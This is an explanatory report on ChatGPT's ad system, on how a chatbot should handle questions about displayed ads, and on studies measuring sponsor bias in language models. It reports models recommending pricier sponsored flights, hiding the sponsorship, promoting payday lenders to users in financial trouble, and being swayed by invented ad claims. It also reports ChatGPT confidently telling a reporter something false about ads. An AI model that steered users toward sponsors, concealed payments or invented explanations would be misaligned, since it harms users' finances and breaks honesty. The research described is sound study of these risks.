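# When users ask a chatbot about an ad it displayed

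## How ads are kept apart from a chatbot's answers, and what a question about an ad changes

Some chatbots now show ads. The best-documented case is OpenAI's ChatGPT, which began showing ads alongside its replies to some users in February 2026. One piece of software picks the ads and another writes the answers, and OpenAI says the ads don't affect the answers. But users see both on the same screen, and they may ask the chatbot whether an advertised product is any good or why the ad is there. The chatbot then has to discuss a company that pays its operator.

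The *answering model* is the language model that writes the chatbot's replies. It bases each reply on its *context*, which is the text and images the service supplies to it. The context usually holds the conversation so far and some instructions from the operator, and it may also hold web pages or files. Training shapes the replies too, but information about an ad that started running this morning can reach the model only through its context. The *ad system* is separate software, with its own models, that chooses ads and displays them beside the replies.

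OpenAI first tested ads with logged-in adults in the United States on its Free and Go tiers, announcing the test on February 9 in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By August 11 ads had also launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and by late October they were in 89 countries, by the company's count. On August 31, OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its ad business had tens of thousands of advertisers and an annualized revenue run rate of $1 billion, which projects the current pace of sales over a year. ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), but the audience for ads is smaller because the Plus, Pro and business plans carry none.

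Other designs write the sponsored message into the answer itself, and for those the separation described below does not exist.

### One turn of a conversation

In a hypothetical example, a user on ChatGPT's Free tier asks for a week of cheap dinners for two, and the answering model replies with a plan built on lentils, eggs and pasta. Below the reply is an ad for Northwind Meals, an invented meal-kit company, that reads "$4.99 a serving, rated #1 for freshness." The pairing is realistic, since OpenAI illustrates its ad matching with a user who researches recipes and sees ads for meal kits.

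Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, engineering leads at OpenAI, described how such an ad comes to be displayed in a post of October 21, 2026. This is very probably the post that OpenAI's *Engineering* page lists, from about that date, as "Rethinking the ad stack around a new user journey". The trade press covered it closely, and the two engineers explained parts of it to AdExchanger.

The conversation goes to both the answering model, which writes the dinner plan, and the ad system, where a language model that OpenAI calls the orchestrator works out what the user might want to buy. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, stresses that the orchestrator interprets intent over several turns, while most ad systems respond to a single search or page view. The orchestrator summarizes the conversation and writes search queries from the summary.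 For the dinner plan, it might search for something like "affordable easy dinners for two". The queries need not resemble anything the user typed. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* retells an example from the post in which a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite, then about a shoe brand's new lines. The orchestrator searches for shoes suited to a hiking trip, although the user never connected the two. If the user has ad personalization turned on, the orchestrator also considers non-sensitive information from past chats.

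The ad system then retrieves possible ads. It converts the conversation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and looks for ads that lie nearby. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), a language model then selects candidates from the results. Further checks cover eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Filters remove duplicates, apply targeting and policy rules, and keep each campaign within its budget. Some policy rules concern the conversation itself, such as those that keep ads away from sensitive topics like health and politics. Datta told AdExchanger that OpenAI turns its written policies into machine-learning models for this purpose. Those models have to distinguish conversations in which a person discusses their own mental health, where no ad may appear,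 from those in which a person is reading up on mental illness in general, where one might.

The remaining candidates enter an auction. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, calls it a relevance-weighted, second-price auction but gives no formula. In the textbook version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the advertiser with the highest product wins and pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose Northwind bids $4 a click with a relevance score of 0.6, and a rival bids $5 with a score of 0.4. The products are 2.4 and 2.0, so Northwind wins with the lower bid and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.6, or about $3.33, for a click. Since the price depends on the rival's bid, an advertiser gains little by bidding less than a click is worth to it. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads, gave AdExchanger the same reason for the design, although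 he called the pricing only "very similar" to a second-price auction.

Published accounts disagree about which part of the system makes the final decision. EconoTimes reports that an auction tool, not the model, determines placement and price, and Search Engine Journal also says the auction selects the winner. AdExchanger says the orchestrator makes the final decision, after assessing an ad's value first to the user and then to the advertiser. The accounts are compatible if the orchestrator's assessment feeds into the relevance scores, but that is a guess. Explaining to a user why Northwind won and its rival lost would require knowing how the final decision is made.

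The winning ad then appears below the reply, with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a description, an image and a link to the landing page. A last check can still suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Often no ad appears, which Datta and Gopalratnam call "an ordinary, successful outcome".

A separate model, not the one answering the user, writes a short, neutral introduction that links the ad to the chat. An invented example for the fictional company Northwind is "For evenings with no time to shop, here is a meal-kit service." Because the introduction appears directly under the chatbot's reply and in much the same voice, a user could easily mistake it for the chatbot's own suggestion.

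According to OpenAI, the ad services, their models and their code are separate from the system that generates replies, and they send nothing back to it. OpenAI says this separation prevents a slow or broken ad service from delaying an answer. It also supports the principle OpenAI calls *answer independence*, which is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

All of this is OpenAI's own description, and it lacks independent confirmation. The press reports don't provide any, since they rest on the same post and on interviews with the same few people. The nearest thing to an outside check is *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop*, an analysis of traffic between ChatGPT and the phones of consenting users. It found that ads travel in the same data stream as the reply but as separate, structured objects, each with fields for the advertiser's name and web address, the headline,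 the body text and the image. A field named "preamble", presumably for the introduction, is empty in the published example. These findings fit OpenAI's account of how ads are delivered. The more important question is what the answering model had in its context when it wrote the reply, which can't be determined from this traffic because the reply is written on OpenAI's servers.

Ads no longer appear only below replies. In October, OpenAI announced visual ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, and Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026) found them live on November 10. These ads disappear once the image is ready, so a user may well ask about one that is no longer on the screen.

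### What happens when the user asks

If the separation works as OpenAI describes, an ad that the user ignores is not in the answering model's context, so it cannot bias the answer towards the sponsor.

Then the user types: "Is this cheaper than groceries?"

The answering model's version of the conversation doesn't include the ad, so "this" has no clear referent. The nearest candidate is the model's own dinner plan, and a model that chose it would give a long answer comparing the supermarket price of lentils with itself. A more careful model would ask what the user means, which is honest but would seem odd to a user who can see the ad on the screen.

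The remedy is to put the ad into the context, and ChatGPT has a menu item for this, "Ask ChatGPT". But the answering model then works from text that Northwind wrote in order to sell meal kits. The path from ad to answer that the design keeps closed is now open, and the user has opened it for a perfectly good reason. Until this point answer independence followed from what the model lacked. From here on it depends on how the model handles what it has, which is much harder to guarantee and to check. (The case is different again if the user has opened a sponsored agent, a chatbot that speaks for the advertiser, which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced as a test in September 2026.)

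A question about an ad can also affect which ads the user sees later, because it becomes part of the conversation that the ad system uses to select ads. Someone who asks what a meal kit costs has given a fairly strong hint of what they might buy. When the US test began, OpenAI listed past interactions with ads among its selection signals, but it is unclear whether a typed question counts as an interaction.

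Telling the answering model nothing about ads is not a safe alternative, because a language model without the relevant facts may still give a confident answer. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* describes a reporter who saw no ads early in the US test and asked ChatGPT why. It replied, with a chart, that sponsored ads appeared only on mobile devices and the reporter was using a web browser. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that this was untrue and that ads would run on both. This is a single anecdote about an early version of the product, but the same kind of mistake could happen whenever a model is asked about an ad system without having reliable information about it, as seems to have happened here.

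### Four questions that need different facts

Most questions users ask about an ad are versions of these four: what is this ad, why am I seeing it, is the product good, and did you recommend it? Each depends on different information, and a model may have what it needs to answer one but no information for answering another.

"What is this ad?" is the easiest question to answer. The model only needs the ad's content, including who the advertiser is, what it offers and where the link leads. It doesn't have to make a judgement, but it does have to attribute claims to the advertiser. "Northwind advertises meals at $4.99 a serving" reports the ad accurately, while "Northwind meals cost $4.99 a serving" presents the advertiser's claim as the chatbot's own.

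"Why am I seeing it?" is harder to answer, because the reason is in the ad system's records and need not appear in the ad or the visible conversation. In an example Awan gave AdExchanger, a user talks about wanting to hike on a trip, the shoes they liked go on sale a few days later, and the ad appears during a chat about how to reword a work email. An answering model that searched the email chat for an explanation would find none, or would make one up. Even when an ad matches the current topic, the reason for it can be unclear. In the traffic analysis, a user planning a sightseeing trip to Beijing received an ad for Grubhub, the food delivery service, with the headline "Get Chinese Food Delivered". A matching system could plausibly have linked the two, but the analyst found no evidence either way on whether earlier conversations played a part.

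OpenAI provides a panel called "About this ad", which tells users why they saw an ad. If the answering model lacks access to the same records, it can truthfully describe how ad selection works in general and point the user to the panel. If it said "You are seeing this because you asked about cheap dinners" or "because Northwind paid the most", it would be presenting a plausible guess as a fact. The highest bid does not necessarily win.

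When the user asks whether the product is good, the ad is of little use as evidence because it establishes little more than what Northwind claims. Whether the kit is cheaper than groceries depends on facts the ad omits: the delivery fee, whether $4.99 is an introductory price, the serving size, and what this household spends on a dinner it cooks from scratch. "Rated #1 for freshness" is even weaker evidence without the name of the rater and a list of the products compared. The answering model has to rely on facts from the user or independent sources, and weigh them against the advertiser's text in its context. Of the four questions, this is the one where commercial influence could do the most harm, because the user may spend money based on the answer.

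If a user asks "Did you recommend it?" about the Northwind ad, the direct answer is no, because the reply proposed lentils, eggs and pasta, and a separate system placed the ad beneath it. The chatbot should also explain that ChatGPT's ad system chose the ad and that Northwind is a paying advertiser. By "you", the user probably means ChatGPT or the company behind it, which selected the ad and earns money from it. "I had nothing to do with that ad" would therefore be true of the answering model but misleading about the service. If the dinner plan itself had named Northwind as an option, a flat denial would be false, and the chatbot would need to tell the user about both the mention and the ad.

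Users combine these questions and often build an assumption into them. For example, the user might follow up with "So why did you suggest it?", which asks for the reason behind the ad and assumes that the chatbot recommended the product. To be helpful, the answering model might describe the merits of meal kits for a couple short of time. Even if that description were accurate, the response would accept the false assumption and recommend a product that the model had not recommended before.

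## How much advertiser text and sponsor instructions change a model's advice

Once a user has shared the Northwind ad, the ad's wording and Northwind's payments to OpenAI could each tilt the model's opinion of the meal kit. The *exposure effect* is the change in a model's judgement that comes from reading advertiser text, whoever paid for it. It could occur even if Northwind had no business with OpenAI and the user had pasted the same ad from a magazine's website. The *payment effect* is the change that comes from the company being a paying advertiser on the same service.

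Suppose a model scores the kit 6 out of 10 from independent facts, 7 after it also reads the ad, and 7.5 if it is also told that Northwind is a paying advertiser and nothing else differs. The exposure effect is 1 point and the payment effect is half a point. The effects can also have opposite signs. If the ad added a point and the information about payment subtracted one, the score would stay at 6, and an auditor who looked only at the final score would miss both effects.

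An operator can prevent payment from influencing a model's advice by giving the model no reason to favour advertisers, but the wording of an ad that the user shares can still influence the advice.

Researchers have mostly measured related effects rather than these. Some instruct a model to favour a sponsor, some reword product descriptions, and others label an item as sponsored. These studies test different causes, and the label often works against the advertiser, although all of them can look like evidence that chatbots are biased towards advertisers.

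### When the operator asks the model to favour a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of sponsor instructions. The researchers had 23 models from seven families play the assistant on a flight-booking site. The *system prompt*, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation starts, named some airlines as sponsors and encouraged the model to favour them. This was worded as a suggestion, so a model could decline without disobeying. A user then asked for a flight, and the model had two to choose from. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial so that no single airline's reputation could explain the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

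Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference, but models recommended the flight more often to users who seemed well-off (64% on average) than to those who seemed to be struggling (49%). Letting the models reason before answering widened this gap, mainly by raising the rate for well-off users.

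Wu and colleagues then gave the models explicit figures for the user's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted a standard model of choice to the results:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) ÷ wealth + γ × (commission rate × sponsored fare)

Here α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the user's cost, and γ is the weight it gives to the site's earnings. For most models, β was clearly positive, while γ was small and inconsistent. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had a β of 2.57 and a γ of 0.01. So the instruction to favour sponsors had a large effect, but the amount the site stood to earn had little. Even when the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time on average.

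In another scenario, the user asked to book a particular non-sponsored flight, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative. GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the condition, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in every trial. The researchers detected no false statements about fares, durations or stopovers, but they found bias in what the models emphasised and omitted. When Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the sponsored flight, it described it more favourably than the requested one at least 93% of the time, whereas Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. Averaged over all models, about 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus, otherwise among the models most protective of users, failed to disclose it in at least 95% of such replies.

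Wu and colleagues tested whether an operator could fix this by telling the model to put the customer first. Many models became less likely to recommend the sponsor, though the reduction was often only partial. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly became more likely to recommend it, and their rates often passed 90% even under an instruction to consider only the user's interests. The researchers don't explain why. An operator who adds such an instruction to the system prompt should therefore check how it changes the model's recommendations.

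Wu and colleagues argue that the result reflects each model's own default, because the prompt left the decision open. One could object that a model which follows its operator's suggestion is doing its job, much as a shop assistant mentions the brand of the month. Either way, a system prompt like this one would break OpenAI's promise of answer independence, and most of the models in the study would have followed it. Answer independence therefore depends on the operator never giving such an instruction, because the model can't be relied on to disregard it.

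### A reproduction, and a user prompt that removes the effect

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten newer open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and on two of the original OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. On average, the open-weight models made sponsored recommendations 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. Individual models ranged from 17% to 81%. All ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight more often to well-off users, as in the original experiments.

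The team reproduced the original results only after fixing three faults in its own software, and the original paper's description would not have helped it avoid any of them. Both studies use a *judge*, a second language model that reads each reply and classifies it. In the first version of the reproduction, the judge could write only 64 tokens (short pieces of text). A judge that reasons before answering used them all on reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded the reply as "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, instead of the roughly 65% implied by the original results. Some of the tested models also put their answers in a data field meant for reasoning, and the software stored an empty reply. The third fault was that the judge could see the tested model's private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt,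 and it counted this as disclosure to the user. Measured concealment fell to 3%, where the team expected about 96%.

Even with the faults fixed, the measured rates depend on which model judges the replies. On the same 1,000 replies from open-weight models, GPT-4o classified 47% as sponsored recommendations, an open-weight judge 65%, and GPT-4o mini 71%. The judges agreed even less on whether a reply concealed the sponsorship. A ten-point difference between two such studies may therefore come from the judges rather than the models being tested.

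The two papers' baselines for GPT-3.5 Turbo look similar but may measure different quantities. Maier and colleagues fitted their own choice model and report a baseline of 0.81, close to the original paper's 0.86. Their figure is on the log-odds scale, where 0.81 means a probability of 69%. The baselines in the original paper's table all lie between 0 and 1, and several are exactly 1.00, which suggests that they are already probabilities. The same table gives Claude 4.5 Opus a baseline of zero. On a log-odds scale, zero would mean a probability of 50%, which doesn't fit a model that never recommended the sponsored flight to well-off users when it could reason at length.

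The pattern in the raw rates is more convincing. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate by no more than a few points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points.

Maier and colleagues also tested what users could do for themselves. In the two-flight experiment, they left the operator's instruction in place and added one of four requests, each at most thirty tokens, to the user's message. The table gives the share of trials in which the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

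| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The result held under all three judges, and on GPT-4o the table request lowered the rate far more than the best system prompt, which only reduced it from 45% to 26%. But the paper's title overstates the table's role. The successful request also included an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone worked nearly as well on the open-weight models. Nobody tested a table without it. The improvement seems to have come from the user supplying a criterion that determined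 the choice, which a user who only wants to know whether something is "any good" hasn't done.

The remedy doesn't apply in one of Wu and colleagues' scenarios, in which a user in serious financial trouble asks for advice and the system prompt encourages the model to promote payday lenders when this is necessary for the user's benefit. Payday loans are short-term and very expensive, and they can trap a person who is already in debt. Every model tested except Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in more than 60% of trials. In the reproduction, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted them in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 out of 1,000.

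The reproduction team counted promotions by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against such loans would also have counted. The team inspected 30 replies and puts the overcount below 2%. That sample is too small to establish the figure, since the error rate could be nearly 10% even if all 30 replies were counted correctly, but an error of that size would barely change the results. Maier and colleagues didn't try their user prompts here. They argue that someone in distress is in no position to comparison-shop, and that the model's safety training is the only control left. Claude refused almost every time, which suggests that such training can work.

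### What advertising copy does without any instruction

An ad that a user shares comes with no instruction to favour the advertiser, so experiments on the wording of advertiser text are closer to this case than experiments on sponsor instructions. They bear on the exposure effect, though in these experiments the model usually sees the copy in a list alongside competing product descriptions.

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, first tested models' brand preferences without any advertising. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices, review counts and descriptions. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. This preference comes from training, not from ad exposure or payment, so a famous advertiser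 would benefit from it whether or not it bought an ad.

The preference was weak, however, and the models relied on reputation when the listing gave no other basis for choosing. When an invented brand had clearly better specifications, the models chose the famous one less than 5% of the time. The authors estimated that the models would choose an unknown brand half the time if its average rating was 0.075 stars higher or its price about 7% lower. Ratings, prices and reviews accounted for 82% of the variation in the rankings across a larger set of trials, and the brand name accounted for about 1%.

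Chu and Hou then kept the specifications identical and gave one invented brand persuasive copy. Without the copy, an invented brand beat the famous one about 4% of the time. Claims of authority, such as a made-up clinical trial, raised this to 73%, with 55% for Claude, 69% for GPT-4o mini and 99% for Gemini. Customer testimonials and similar social proof raised it to 51% on average, while claims of scarcity raised it to only 12% and warnings about missing out to 10%. Copy that resembled evidence influenced the models much more than familiar sales pressure did, even though the evidence was invented and the models had no way to check it.

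Stronger claims did not always make a model more likely to choose the advertised brand. Claude chose the brand with invented evidence 14% of the time when the claims were subtle, 55% when they were moderate and 9% when they were aggressive. GPT-4o mini's rate rose steadily from 15% to 93% over the same range. The paper presents these curves as exploratory because it tested only three levels of intensity per model. Still, the difference suggests that a precaution that works for one model may not work for another.

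Chu and Hou also found that the authority claims in the copy had the same effect as adding about 0.17 stars to a product's rating or cutting its price by 15%. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) similarly expresses each marketing cue as the price premium it can offset for an AI shopping agent, a model that chooses products on a user's behalf. The agents responded to some cues but not others, and strongly preferred whichever product came first.

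Expressing the effect as a share of the price is useful because win rates exaggerate it. When two products are otherwise identical, a very slight preference is enough to decide every contest, so a 73% win rate can come from an advantage that would hardly matter between products that really differ. Still, an effect worth 15% of the price is large for a sentence that costs nothing to write.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, studied how AI agents choose software tools, such as a weather service or an email sender. Agents often select these tools from public directories in which each provider writes its own description. Wang gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, pairs of listings that differed in one respect and required them to pick one listing from each pair. He fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. Some listings included praise that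 contained nothing checkable, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Four kinds of praise together raised the share of trials in which a model picked the tool by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a forecast grid, raised that share about as much as a single superlative.

Wang also tested whether praise could make a model choose a tool that couldn't do the job. Praise never helped a tool that covered the wrong region or language, but it did help when the tool's limit was a number. GPT-5.4 nano picked a tool with too small a limit in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it, and for mini the figure rose from 0% to 21%. The errors were most common when the model had to do more than read off one number, such as comparing a five-minute job with limits of 10 seconds and 30 minutes. Wang made this split after seeing the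 data, and it rests on a handful of applications, so the cause is uncertain. The Northwind ad could raise the same difficulty, though, since it quotes a price per serving while a household thinks of groceries by the week.

When Wang moved the capabilities and limits from prose into labelled fields and removed the praise, nano's correct choices on numeric limits rose from 49% to 88%. With the praise removed but the prose kept, nano chose correctly in 84% of trials. The fields helped mainly by weakening the sales language.

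The two studies seem to disagree about invented evidence. In an earlier, exploratory experiment, Wang added made-up statistics and endorsements to a description already full of praise, which worsened the listing's result by 2 points. In Chu and Hou's study, such claims were the most effective copy. The likely reason is that Chu and Hou added the claims to a neutral description, while Wang added them to one that was already winning most of its contests. More claims may add little once a listing has an advantage.

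Many ordinary edits have little effect. MediaCat's *AI shopping agents prefer bot-written copy, study finds* describes an experiment in which replacing a human-written product description with an AI-written one increased the product's market share by 2.69% on average. Most of the changes did little, but a quarter made a large difference, and one phone cover gained 23.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An average can therefore hide the few ads whose wording suits a particular model.

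Persuasive wording in independent sources can also change a model's advice. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* tested seven models on the kind of comparison articles they find on the web when answering questions such as which magnesium supplement is best. It applied 19 influence techniques from advertising and communication research to the articles but left the product specifications unchanged. All seven models changed their rankings, and one technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases. Defences against hidden malicious instructions were largely ineffective, as one would expect, since persuasive prose contains no instruction to detect. Cleaning up the documents and having the user state the criteria for the choice both worked better. The benefit of stating criteria fits the results of Maier and colleagues, whose successful prompts also gave the model a criterion.

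### What the word "Sponsored" does

A label indicates to the model that someone has paid for an item's position. In most experiments the label hurts the item, though one might expect it to help if models favored companies simply for paying.

In Wang's exploratory study, a "Sponsored" label reduced the share of trials in which models picked the tool with the sales-heavy description. The share fell by 34 points for o4-mini, 29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 27 for GPT-5.4 nano and 26 for GPT-5.4 mini, but hardly changed for DeepSeek-V3. Claude's drop was larger than its original preference for the sales-heavy description, which was 18 points above an even split, although the two figures may not cover the same tools. Wang also tried a warning in the system prompt that some of the tools came from commercial partners. This reduced the share only for Claude, by 12 points. A label on the item therefore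 seems to work better than a general warning. Wang chose the tool categories because earlier runs had shown large effects there, so the size of these drops is less reliable than their direction.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2026), Allouah and colleagues found that a sponsored label makes a shopping agent less likely to select an item, according to *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026). *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that the agents in the same study responded differently to endorsements from the platform itself. A model may therefore treat "this company paid" and "this shop recommends it" as quite different information, even if both messages come from the same commercial arrangement.

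A model's advice also depends on whom it is told it works for. In *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), Wadi and Ma varied the party a shopping agent acts for. Pouryousef and colleagues report that the penalty for sponsored items weakened when the system prompt named a booking platform as that party. The model in the flight experiments also worked for a booking site. A "sponsored" label can count against an item much more when the agent shops for a customer than when it works for the seller. ChatGPT's position is ambiguous because it answers for the user but belongs to a company that sells the ads.

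Results from *CAVEAT* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use simulated shopping sites, point the other way. When the site placed its preferred products near the top of the search results and labelled them as sponsored, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low reasoning setting, bought the best product in 63% of trials, down from 100%. Moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from 0 to 48 out of 60. The agent clearly didn't avoid sponsored items, but the test changed position and label together, and position alone can have a large effect. In Wang's trials with identical listings, the two OpenAI models favoured the first listing by 72 points, while Claude tended to pick the second. The prominent slot may have helped the inferior product more than the label hurt it.

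A label can also affect a model's advice only if it reaches the model. Pouryousef and colleagues examined ads in the results that outside software tools return to AI agents. Of the 6,499 ads they found, 9% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42% did not disclose that they were commercial by any of the study's five measures. Ads in tool results are rare, and fewer than 1% of the openly accessible tool servers showed any sign of them. But an answering model that looks for independent information about Northwind could still find paid material with nothing to identify it as paid.

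### What carries over to a user who shares an ad

There appears to be no published experiment in which a user shares an ad from a chatbot's own ad system and the answering model then gives an opinion of the product. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that earlier experiments used ads and prompts written by researchers. The only audit they know of that examined ads in a working chatbot found that ChatGPT displays its ads separately from its replies. That finding doesn't show how an ad affects an answer once the user has brought it into the conversation. A direct test is possible, and this report describes it later with other ways to check answers about advertisers.

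The flight experiments don't show how much payment affects ChatGPT's advice. The rates of 50% or 83% come from models whose operator had asked them to favour a sponsor, and if OpenAI's account is right, its answering model receives no such request. Other results suggest that telling a model about a payment does little by itself to help the advertiser. The size of the commission barely mattered, a warning about commercial partners had no effect on four of the five models, and labels mostly made an item less likely to be chosen. But no advertiser in these experiments paid the company that built the model. Training could also make a model favour advertisers in ways that no system prompt would reveal. There is no evidence that OpenAI's training does this, and the experiments could not have detected it.

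An exposure effect is much more likely, and it should usually favour the advertiser. Northwind's "rated #1 for freshness" resembles the authority claims that Chu and Hou found very effective, especially when only one brand made them. The famous brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20% when one invented brand made authority claims, but recovered to 94% when all nine invented brands did. Sharing a single ad is similar to the one-brand case because the model sees only Northwind's claims, although the alternative here is a plan built on lentils and eggs, not a rival brand.

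The size of the effect is hard to predict. The experiments forced a choice between close substitutes, while a model discussing a shared ad writes several sentences and can qualify its opinion. It might call the kit convenient and repeat the price but leave out the delivery fee. Counting which product the model chose would miss this omission, yet the reply could still persuade the user to order. Similarly, the models in Wu and colleagues' study described the sponsored flight more favorably without making false statements. The experiments could also overstate the effect, because a forced choice can make a negligible preference look large. When the models had solid facts about quality and price, those facts outweighed brand names by a wide margin. A model with grocery prices and Northwind's full terms in its context should therefore be harder to sway than one that has only the ad.

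The wording of the user's question probably matters too. Models did better when the user supplied a criterion, as in "Is this cheaper than groceries?" When the user asks "Is this any good?", the model has to decide what counts as good, and the only criteria suggested to it are the qualities Northwind chose to advertise.

An answer can also be unfair to the advertiser. The model has to treat the shared text as an ad to attribute its claims correctly, but doing so may also lead it to rate the product lower, regardless of the product's merits. If Northwind's kit did suit this household, a model that rated it lower because it was advertised would be giving bad advice, and the user would have no way to notice.

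## What the model should know about an ad before anyone asks

Advertiser text can bias a model's advice, so a designer has to decide how much of it to give the answering model before the user asks about an ad. Withholding all of it also causes a problem, because the user can then ask about an ad that isn't in the model's input. The designer has five main options.

| The designer's choice | At its best | How it typically fails |
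|---|---|---|
| The model knows nothing about ads | No ad can affect an answer | The model guesses what the user is looking at, or makes up facts about the ads |
| The model knows that ads may appear, but not which | It can ask whether the user means an ad, and explain how to share it | It can't warn about a misleading ad, and its general facts go out of date |
| The model can look up the displayed ad when a question refers to it | The user gets an answer without any extra step | The model fetches an ad when the user meant something else |
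| Every displayed ad enters the context | The model can identify any ad and warn about it unprompted | Advertiser text can affect every later answer |
| The service carries no ads | The operator earns nothing by steering users towards an advertiser | Other income has to pay for free users, who may get less |

### What OpenAI chose

OpenAI tells users on its help page, "By default, ChatGPT can't see the ads shown to you." Asad Awan of OpenAI's ads team said in the OpenAI Podcast's *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), released the day the US test began, that "the model doesn't know whether an ad is there or not." He said that if a user asks what an ad says, the model will answer that it doesn't know. The user has to press a button to share the ad. Awan compared this to finding a link on the internet and asking ChatGPT about it.

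Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT* reports Awan as saying that the model can't refer to an ad unless the user explicitly asks about one. By his account, typing a question isn't enough, because the model learns about the ad only when the user presses the button. He described this as how "the first experience" works, so OpenAI may change it.

None of this shows whether the answering model has any information that ChatGPT carries ads. A model in either of the first two rows of the table could have given Awan's "I actually don't know" answer, but the two behave quite differently when a user's question doesn't mention an ad.

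### "Is that one any good?"

The user who asked for cheap dinners might type "Is that one any good?" under the Northwind ad. If the ad isn't in the model's context, the model may take "that one" to mean the last dinner on its list, a lentil soup, and reply, "Yes, it's cheap, filling and easy to make for two."

The user, who is looking at the ad, reads this as praise for Northwind. No advertiser text reached the model and answer independence held, yet the user wrongly thinks the model recommended Northwind. If the question had been more specific, such as one about grocery prices, a misunderstanding would probably have led to an odd answer that the user would notice. Here the wrong answer makes sense to the user. Someone reading the transcript wouldn't notice the mistake either, because it contains a question about "that one" and a sensible reply about soup.

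Users seem likely to type questions about ads to the chatbot. In the user study in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), many more participants tried to ask about or remove ads by typing to the chatbot than clicked the link that disclosed the advertising. Those ads appeared inside the chatbot's replies, so typing was a more natural response than it would be to an ad in a separate box with its own menu. Even so, designers who rely on users finding a menu item should expect many of them to try the text box first.

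Some participants told the chatbot to stop serving ads. A model that has no information about the ad system might agree even though it can't stop the ads, and the next ad would then look like a broken promise.

The default also prevents the model from warning users. If Northwind's $4.99 price applied only to the first box, the answering model might well identify that possibility from its training data about meal kits, but it isn't given the price. OpenAI's "Report ad" option hides the ad and sends it to the company's reviewers, but it only helps users who already suspect a problem, and they need a warning less.

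This drawback is real but limited, because the warning doesn't have to come from the model that writes the answers. A separate model could check each ad against its landing page before the ad runs, and the answering model would never have to read it. When the US test began, OpenAI said it would build protections against scams and misleading ads, but gave no details of how they would work.

### Telling the model that ads exist

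An operator can remove much of the confusion by adding a few sentences about ads to the system prompt. If they include the fact that an ad may be on the screen, the model can answer "Is that one any good?" with "Do you mean the lentil soup or an ad? I can't see ads unless you share them." It can then tell the user where to find the ad's menu. This information doesn't name an advertiser, so it is unlikely to bias the model towards one.

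In the first week of the US test, AdExchanger found that ChatGPT had wrongly told a reporter that ads appeared only on mobile devices. Such a briefing should prevent this kind of mistake. OpenAI's spokesperson told AdExchanger that only some eligible users were in the test that week, and that they would see an ad only when one was relevant to the conversation. The model lacked these facts, so the right answer was something like "OpenAI is testing ads with some users, and I can't tell whether you are one of them."

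That week, Awan was saying that the model would admit to not knowing about an ad. Awan was talking about the content of a particular ad, while the reporter asked how ads worked in general. A model can admit that it can't see an ad and still invent an explanation of the ad system, so the briefing has to cover both. It's unclear what information about ads ChatGPT had when it answered the reporter.

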